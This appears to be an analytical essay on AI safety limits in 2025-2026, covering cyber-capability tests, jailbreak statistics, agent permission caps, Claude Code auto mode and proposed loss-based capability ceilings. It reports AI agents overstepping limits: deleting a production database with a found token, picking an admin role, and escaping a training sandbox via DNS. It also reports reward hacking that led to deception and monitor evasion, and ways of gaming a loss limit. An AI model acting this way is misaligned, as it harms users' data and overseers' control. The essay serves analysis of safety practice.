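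Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that its safeguards were off. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. But an inability argument has to hold without safeguards, so testing with them off was the right way to check it. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its true success rate under these conditions at 78 percent or higher, with 95 percent confidence. The missing defenders and the head start leave some doubt about how it would do against an alert company, but a developer couldn't base a safety case on that doubt.

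Irregular's tests also show a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, but neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

Capability tests also become obsolete quickly. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, slightly longer than the institute's last estimate of how long cyber time horizons take to double. The head of the institute had expected the range to remain useful for much longer. Once a model completes every run, the range can't measure how much better the next model is. Testers who want to argue that a model is not capable enough to do harm therefore have to finish each new test before models can pass it.

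### What the replacement safeguards are worth

Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would move from arguing that a model is unable to do harm to relying on control, meaning restrictions that a capable model or its users can't get around. They expected developers to turn next to trustworthiness, meaning evidence that a model won't do harm even though it could. Classifiers, monitoring and access rules are forms of control, while trained refusals depend on the model's own behavior. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warned that developers would come to rely on such arguments just as the stakes rose.

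Anthropic and OpenAI both responded in time. They identified the premise that had failed and added other protections before release, and OpenAI delayed its model to do so. Boeing took neither step when it extended MCAS.

The protections are weaker than real inability. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the share of test requests it didn't refuse, an attacker would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. At GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal rate, the chance would be 65 percent after two attempts. The improvement is large, but refusals alone wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. The calculation leaves out the classifiers and account monitoring, which exist to catch people who keep trying, and one forbidden answer is far from a completed attack. However, the AI Security Institute published an automated technique in February 2026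 that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Tests of whether GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks have produced conflicting results. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, the AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in the institute's own simulations. Both results may be correct, because the two sets of tests used different situations. Together they suggest that a model that behaves well in one test may not in another.

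OpenAI can also change these safeguards. Three days after saying that Astra might be Critical, it introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer cyber restrictions for approved security professionals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). There's a good case for this, since defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and many had complained that the models refused legitimate work. But safety then depends partly on how well OpenAI vets its customers.

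Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 were a fairer substitute for a capability limit than OpenAI's in 2026, although OpenAI's were probably stronger. Opus 4 may still have been too weak to help much with a weapon, so its safeguards may have been only a second protection. Astra is known to be capable, so its safeguards are the only protection against misuse. They seem adequate against casual misuse and against moderately skilled attackers, whom monitoring has a reasonable chance of catching. They would not stop a state that stole the weights, because it could run the model without them.

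Safeguards on one company's model also don't prevent misuse of other models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller gap than the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. Anyone can run such a model without classifiers or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. If the gap stayed the same, models with GPT-6 Astra's abilities would be freely available by about spring 2027. The Institute cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match even the jumps of spring 2026, so they may well take longer to catch up.

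## 2023 to 2026: permission caps on AI agents

A permission cap is an enforced limit on which actions an AI agent may take and which files, accounts or networks it may use. Unlike a limit on request volume, it can rule out an action entirely.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic believes better models and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. If failures became ten times rarer but each could do a hundred times the damage, the expected damage would still rise tenfold. A year earlier, Anthropic would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but by May 2026 that level of access was "routine".

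### Five layers around one bug fix

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax, and the owner asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent has to read the code, find the error, edit a file, run the tests and submit the change. The owner could restrict the agent in five ways.

| Layer | Setting for this task | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can open files but not change them while it looks for the error | Broken or deleted code | Leaking what it reads |
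| Allowed commands | It can run the tests and view earlier changes | Deleting the customer database | Misusing a command on the list |
| Sandbox | It works on an isolated copy of the code with no internet connection | Damage to other files, and leaks | Bad edits to the copy |
| Spending cap | It can use $20 of computing | A huge bill from retrying all night | Any harm that costs less than $20 |
| Human approval | A person reviews the change before it goes live | A wrong fix that overcharges customers | Mistakes the reviewer misses |

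Commercial coding agents combine several of these limits. OpenAI's Codex can edit files in its workspace and run routine local commands, but it has no network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex always asks for approval before using an outside tool in a way that the tool's maker has labeled destructive. This protection depends on the labels being accurate. OpenAI (2026) lists sites that Codex may and may not contact when its own staff use it, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

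Human approval works only if the person can judge the request. A developer can usually tell what a command will do, but many office workers can't. Anthropic therefore built Cowork, its agent for office work, around a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can open only the folders shared with it.

### Least privilege

The usual rule for choosing permissions is least privilege. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as operating "with the minimal set of powers needed to get the job done". Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. The agent fixing the tax bug needs the shop's code and a few invented orders to test it on, but not real customers' addresses.

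Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended listing what a program may do instead of what it may not. People find out that they left a useful command off a list of allowed ones as soon as the agent gets stuck, but they may not find out that they left a dangerous command off a list of banned ones until an agent uses it.

Two permissions can each be harmless and still be dangerous together. Reading customer records does little harm if nothing can leave the machine, and internet access does little harm if the agent has nothing private to send. An agent with both could send the records to a stranger after reading malicious instructions on a web page. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) concludes that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network access. An owner therefore has to review permissions as a set. Twenty permissions form

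20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs

and adding one more creates 20 new pairs, however innocent it looks alone.

A single permission can also allow more than the person granting it intended. After an outside researcher reported a data leak, Anthropic concluded that allowing an agent to contact a website lets it use every function available there. Agents can grant too much access when they set permissions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control, which an automatic check blocked.

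### Audits, logs and tests

A configuration audit compares an agent's actual settings with the intended ones. This is easiest when users can't change them, so OpenAI enforces some Codex settings across the whole company. Where users write their own rules, the actual settings can differ greatly from the intended ones. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Anthropic puts the share with rules allowing any command at 5 percent, and with rules nearly as broad at another 43 percent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the agent could do far more than a description of the default settings would suggest.

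Logs show what an agent did with its permissions. OpenAI's logs record the user's request, each approval decision, the result of each action, and which network connections the system allowed or blocked. But a log can't stop a mistake that happens before anyone reads it, and isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. The virtual machine that confined Anthropic's Cowork also kept customers' security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic gave administrators event logs to retrieve afterward, but acknowledged that these were no substitute for live monitoring.

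Tests are the most direct evidence. The shop's owner can put a dummy customer file outside the sandbox, tell the agent to open it and check that the attempt fails, then repeat the test whenever the settings change. One failed attempt is good evidence about a fixed rule, because the computer applies it the same way each time, but weak evidence about an AI reviewer, which may block one dangerous command and allow the next.

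### Why tools tend to become agents

The tightest permission cap would let an AI only give advice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people would not stick to this limit, for two reasons.

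One reason is economic. A person who has to carry out or approve every step becomes the bottleneck. If that person accounts for a share *h* of the total time, and the AI does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Say a bug fix takes 30 minutes of an agent's work and 30 minutes of waiting for approvals. An agent ten times as fast would cut the total from 60 minutes to 33, which is less than a twofold gain. Waiting would then take up 91 percent of the time instead of half, so the incentive to remove the approvals grows as the agent improves.

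The other reason is that acting makes an AI better at thinking. An agent can choose what to look up, try an idea and learn from the result. A coding agent can run the tests to find out whether its fix works, while an adviser has to guess. Branwen adds that an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act, so it should never perform worse than one, as long as it learns when acting doesn't help.

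Eric Drexler replied in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agents. The spread of coding agents counts against that so far. A better reply is that agents don't need broad access. Much of a model's ability comes from training on a fixed body of text, and restricting the software around the model doesn't remove that ability. The agent fixing the tax bug gains a lot from running tests and nothing from permission to delete customer records. Branwen's argument is therefore strong against requiring a person to approve every step, but much weaker against a sandbox that contains everything the task needs.

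### Claude Code and Codex stop asking

Claude Code's history fits this pattern. The first version could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network. Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention to the approval requests. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox in which Claude could work without asking, and this cut requests by 84 percent in internal use.

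In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides on risky actions instead of the user. Until then, the default had been to ask the user before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

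Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets the agent read files and edit the project without review. For most other actions, a classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. A quick check flags doubtful actions, and a slower check reviews the flagged ones. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode also ignores very broad permission rules that users have written, so it sets a tighter cap than those users had before.

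The slower check reduces interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. With both checks, the figures were 0.4 percent and 17 percent. The 17 percent comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, so the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

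OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would previously have required a person's approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and rejected 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. In tests on invented cases of an agent going too far, the reviewer stopped 90.3 percent.

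OpenAI has been more cautious about the default. In September 2026, it still recommended "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users had to switch on automatic review themselves.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

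Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was steady, with no jump when a new model came out, so Anthropic thinks increasing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Interrupting is a poor defense against an action that takes seconds and can't be undone.

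Among companies that build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds.

### Are fewer checks safer?

Both companies argue that constant requests for approval make people less safe. Trębacz and colleagues say users respond by turning off the restrictions, writing rules that allow too much, or approving commands they don't understand. Anthropic found that users accepted 93 percent of requests in March 2026 and 97 percent in August.

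Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so those percentages don't prove carelessness. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99 percent. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

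The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so they added very little to the classifier. They let through 910 commands in total, almost eight times as many as auto mode. Automatic approval could still make people less safe by encouraging them to run agents for longer, but agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous actions to cancel out the benefit.

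The experiment probably exaggerates human inattention, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic's figures from real use show a smaller gap. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, and an AI model graded the harm. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes.

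Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it misses 11 percent. Anthropic wrote in March that the change was "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been checking every action carefully, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

I think the makers are right about routine approvals. Anthropic tested the replacement before making it the default, so the change is close to a justified increase for users who had stopped reading the requests. The same evidence supports keeping a few human checks where mistakes are permanent. Anthropic opposes laws requiring a person to approve every action, but it estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions in its sample of companies' agents were irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions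 a day would need approval for 8, few enough for someone to read each request properly.

### Accidents with too much access

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent took 9 seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

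Crane, the founder of PocketOS, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete production data. His backup was three months old, and he spent the day after the deletion helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. The project's instructions had told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", so they don't count as a permission cap.

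Crane blamed Railway, the company that hosted the database, for offering no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the company hadn't made it obvious which to choose. Railway recovered the data within days. It also changed its programming interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours, during which users can cancel it, as they already could on the website. The delay also protects against people's mistakes. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a support request, another customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same command eleven days before the PocketOS accident.

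The cause of an earlier accident at Amazon is in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's Kiro agent caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. The agent reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon called the event brief, blamed "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or manual action.

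Even by Amazon's account, the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Least privilege guards against this kind of mistake, whether a person or an agent makes it. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, so the accident here led to a tighter cap.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

Most permission systems judge one action at a time. OpenAI found this inadequate for a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods, because steps that looked acceptable individually could add up to something nobody would have approved. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) reports that the model took unwanted actions during limited internal use, including some outside the limits set for it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access to the model.

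Before restoring access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to keep following its instructions over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it.
- It made sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

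OpenAI was right to find out what had failed and test a new protection before it restored access, but its published evidence is thin. It didn't report a catch rate or how many situations it replayed, and the model didn't necessarily attempt the same actions the second time. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about, while the original problem was behavior that its tests had not anticipated.

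## Late 2026: proposals for an agreed ceiling on AI capability

A permission cap restricts one agent in one setting. In autumn 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss a much broader limit, one on how capable any developer's models may become, including models it never releases. AI companies already had capability thresholds in their own frameworks, but each company decided for itself when to go past them, whereas an agreed ceiling would bind rival companies at the same time.

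### The September warnings and OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to do the right thing by human standards.) OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki gave three reasons why this was becoming less reliable:

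- Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which the company has to supervise, and supervision gives a model a reason to hide things.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining makes them smarter even when they write out no reasoning at all.

He wanted safety requirements that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. But he also said the strongest reason to keep going was that defenders need powerful AI to protect against other AI.

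A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, though he expected that progress would still seem fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. That is a good reason for someone else to do the checking, though it doesn't count against slowing down. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

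On September 25, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models, while ChatGPT and its other public products kept running. Five days earlier, an agent in a training sandbox had exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack in July had proved insufficient, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026).

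Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. The company later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The main argument for a shared limit is that a company that stops alone loses ground to those that continue. Governments could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to stop, but President Trump told reporters that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

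### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it hasn't seen. The tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token and calculates −ln *p*. The loss is the average of these values, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a test has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. Then

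loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.75

perplexity = *e*^0.75 = 2.1

On average, this model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.1 equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Lower scores mean a better model, so a ceiling on capability sets a minimum loss.

### Pachocki's common limits

On November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use prediction loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He argued that the many techniques of AI development mostly make use of intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. To start, he published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training.

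*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). On the same assumption, perplexity in that range would be about 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss.

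Pachocki proposed that developers commit to a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also wanted shared rules in place, by the time anyone first uses such models, for testing them and challenging their safety cases. He didn't say where the first limit should be, as Stanciuc noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026).

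There may be little time to choose a ceiling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than 5 months at the new one. The acceleration may be partly an artifact. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the researcher Toby Ord raised that concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the acceleration.

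### Altman and Brockman's rising limits

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman put the idea in more political terms in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say they would rather never build it than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes their two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer has to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

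Altman and Brockman did not specify a number for the ceiling, who would verify compliance, or the penalty for exceeding it. They also left society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their essay, called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

Downes is too quick to dismiss limits that can rise. The UN's speed limit for automated lane keeping rose, but it was still a real limit because carmakers could not exceed it until governments had agreed on new requirements. His objection is fair as long as nobody has defined "sufficient safeguards", since a company under commercial pressure can then decide that it has them.

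The reference to human abilities is a weaker part of the proposal. People can do more with AI than without it, so a better model could raise the human baseline and therefore the permitted level of AI. But a programmer who writes ten times as much code with an AI agent isn't ten times better at noticing when the agent misbehaves. If human ability is to count toward a higher limit, it should be the ability to supervise AI.

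### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

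Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss values with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index combines results from many benchmarks into one score and puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so models don't all have to take the same tests. The last column below applies an invented limit of 0.89 to Kaplan's figures, which are listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

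| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Limit of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | allowed |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | allowed |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | blocked |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

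Independent data also suggest this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was still falling slowly then, and it hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the score through the way they set up training or format the test. Gaming a limit on loss would mean making the model look worse, which is easy. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. A subtler trick would also work. If a developer lowered the model's probability for one common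 symbol, making up 1 percent of the test, from 0.5 to 0.0001, the loss would rise by

0.01 × ln(0.5 / 0.0001) = 0.085

That would turn a score of 0.68 into 0.765, and the developer could undo the damage in later training. An inspector would probably notice this particular trick from the loss for each symbol, but would not notice it from the average alone.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) supports this with Anthropic research from November 2025, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and evade monitoring.

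In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models, and their share of its computing power fell by 59 percent within a week. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The figures suggest that a company that limits one kind of work can easily shift its computing power to another, though they don't show how much of the increase went to reinforcement learning.

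Pachocki fears that better pretraining lets a model do more reasoning that nobody can read, while Kaplan fears that more reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to reason about how to cheat. A limit on loss would reduce the first risk but could increase the second. Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan has shown which effect is larger.

Kaplan would track several things together: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last matters to him because he wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures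 are closer to the feared harm than loss is, but they are harder to turn into a single limit, and Anthropic has not named one either.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much models would still improve if their loss stopped falling. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch's index to a linear function of the underlying pretrained model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 percent of that progress (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75) would have continued if loss had been capped.

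On those figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, so over two years models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. A developer whose safety case depended on being 14 points below a dangerous level would use up that margin in two years without breaking the agreement. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, and a cap would give their developers a stronger reason to improve everything else.

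Ivanov points out that halving progress could still be very valuable. But some critics think the cap limits the wrong thing. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argued that research would continue while the limit held, so developers would accumulate better training methods. If OpenAI's methods kept improving at the 2026 rate, a one-year hold could end in a sudden drop of 0.156, as much as the company achieved in seven years at the old rate. A thief or a rival outside the agreement could use the same methods before the hold ended.

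Stein-Perlman prefers to cap computing power. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting how much computing power companies use to make models more capable. The paper would count doubtful cases as capability work, because companies would otherwise relabel their projects to escape the limit. This limit would slow the research itself, but more efficient training methods would let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. A loss limit accounts for gains in pretraining efficiency. Each limit covers fairly well what the other misses, and an agreement could include both.

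### What score is dangerous?

A safety argument from weakness has to start by identifying a harm and the capability needed to cause it. Nobody has established which loss values correspond to such capabilities. Pachocki wrote that he doesn't know which new abilities will appear between losses of 0.70 and 0.68, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which of the earlier values. The 2006 cap of 150 newtons on cobots had the same problem because it wasn't based on injury data.

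The cobot cap also applied at the flange, before the customer attached a tool, much as a loss limit applies before reinforcement learning and before anyone connects the model to the internet. O’Shei (2026) objects on these grounds in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, writing that perplexity can't show what an agent will do with an API key (a credential for using online services). The shortfall premise fails if loss is the only measure, because a model can stay above the agreed loss while its effective capability goes well past the level the signatories had in mind.

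### Who would check?

Each company now measures loss on its own code, so people can compare only the slopes of the curves, according to Kaplan. A loss limit of 0.70 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Part of the problem is that models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If the first splits the file into 1,600 tokens and the second into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.75 and 0.67. The first then seems safely short of Pachocki's danger zone, and the second seems beyond it. Davidmanheim says Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive rule would treat them unfairly. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, since a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. Ivanov's scores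 already include such a correction.

Choosing the test text is harder. An outside evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and run every company's pretrained models on it. Secrecy usually prevents inflated scores, but here it would be needed because a developer trying to stay under a capability limit would use the text to train its model to predict it badly.

Kaplan's post includes outside evaluators working inside the companies, whereas neither of OpenAI's November essays mentions outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief. Recent experience suggests that such access can work but that the public will see little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said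 it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, but such redactions mean rivals would have to trust an evaluator's word that Anthropic was keeping to the limit.

### Can a ceiling that is meant to rise support a safety argument?

A capability ceiling that rises can still support a safety argument for as long as each level lasts, if the conditions for raising it are strict enough. Pachocki's proposal rightly puts the new protection before the higher limit. After the first increase, though, the safety argument depends on monitoring as well as on the model's weakness, and Pachocki expects monitoring to become less reliable as loss falls. A monitor that passes its test at a loss of 0.70 may fail at 0.65, so each increase needs a new test on the more capable model.

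When Boeing repaired MCAS, it replaced the system's fixed angle limit with one based on what a pilot can overcome. This suggests a better way to write the limit on AI capability. Developers could agree that no model may become too capable for the available monitors, and define "too capable" with a test. For example, an outside evaluator might train a copy of the model to attempt sabotage in secret and require the monitors to catch 99 percent of the attempts.

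Loss would still be useful as a trigger for that test. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when the model has had little practice at acting on its own. An agreement could require any developer whose model reaches a loss of 0.70 to pause training until its monitors pass the test. The pause would last as long as that took, whatever it cost the company.

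## Why limits rise and why some hold

Most of the limits on robots, aircraft and chatbots have risen, and OpenAI's leaders expect any agreed ceiling on AI capability to rise too. Researchers began studying how organizations use up safety margins long before chatbots had limits. Their explanations fit some of these cases much better than others.

### Cheaper and easier, a little at a time

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as taking place between three boundaries, beyond which the company goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work is no longer safe. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs. They tend to keep the ones that take less effort, and managers encourage the ones that cost less. Both pressures push work away from the first two boundaries and toward the third.

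Nobody has to intend this. Imagine a team that changes a machine's speed limit by 5 percent at a time, up as often as down. It keeps 80 percent of the increases, because they save time, but only 40 percent of the decreases. The average change is then

0.5 × 0.8 × 5% − 0.5 × 0.4 × 5% = 1%

and after 70 changes the limit has roughly doubled.

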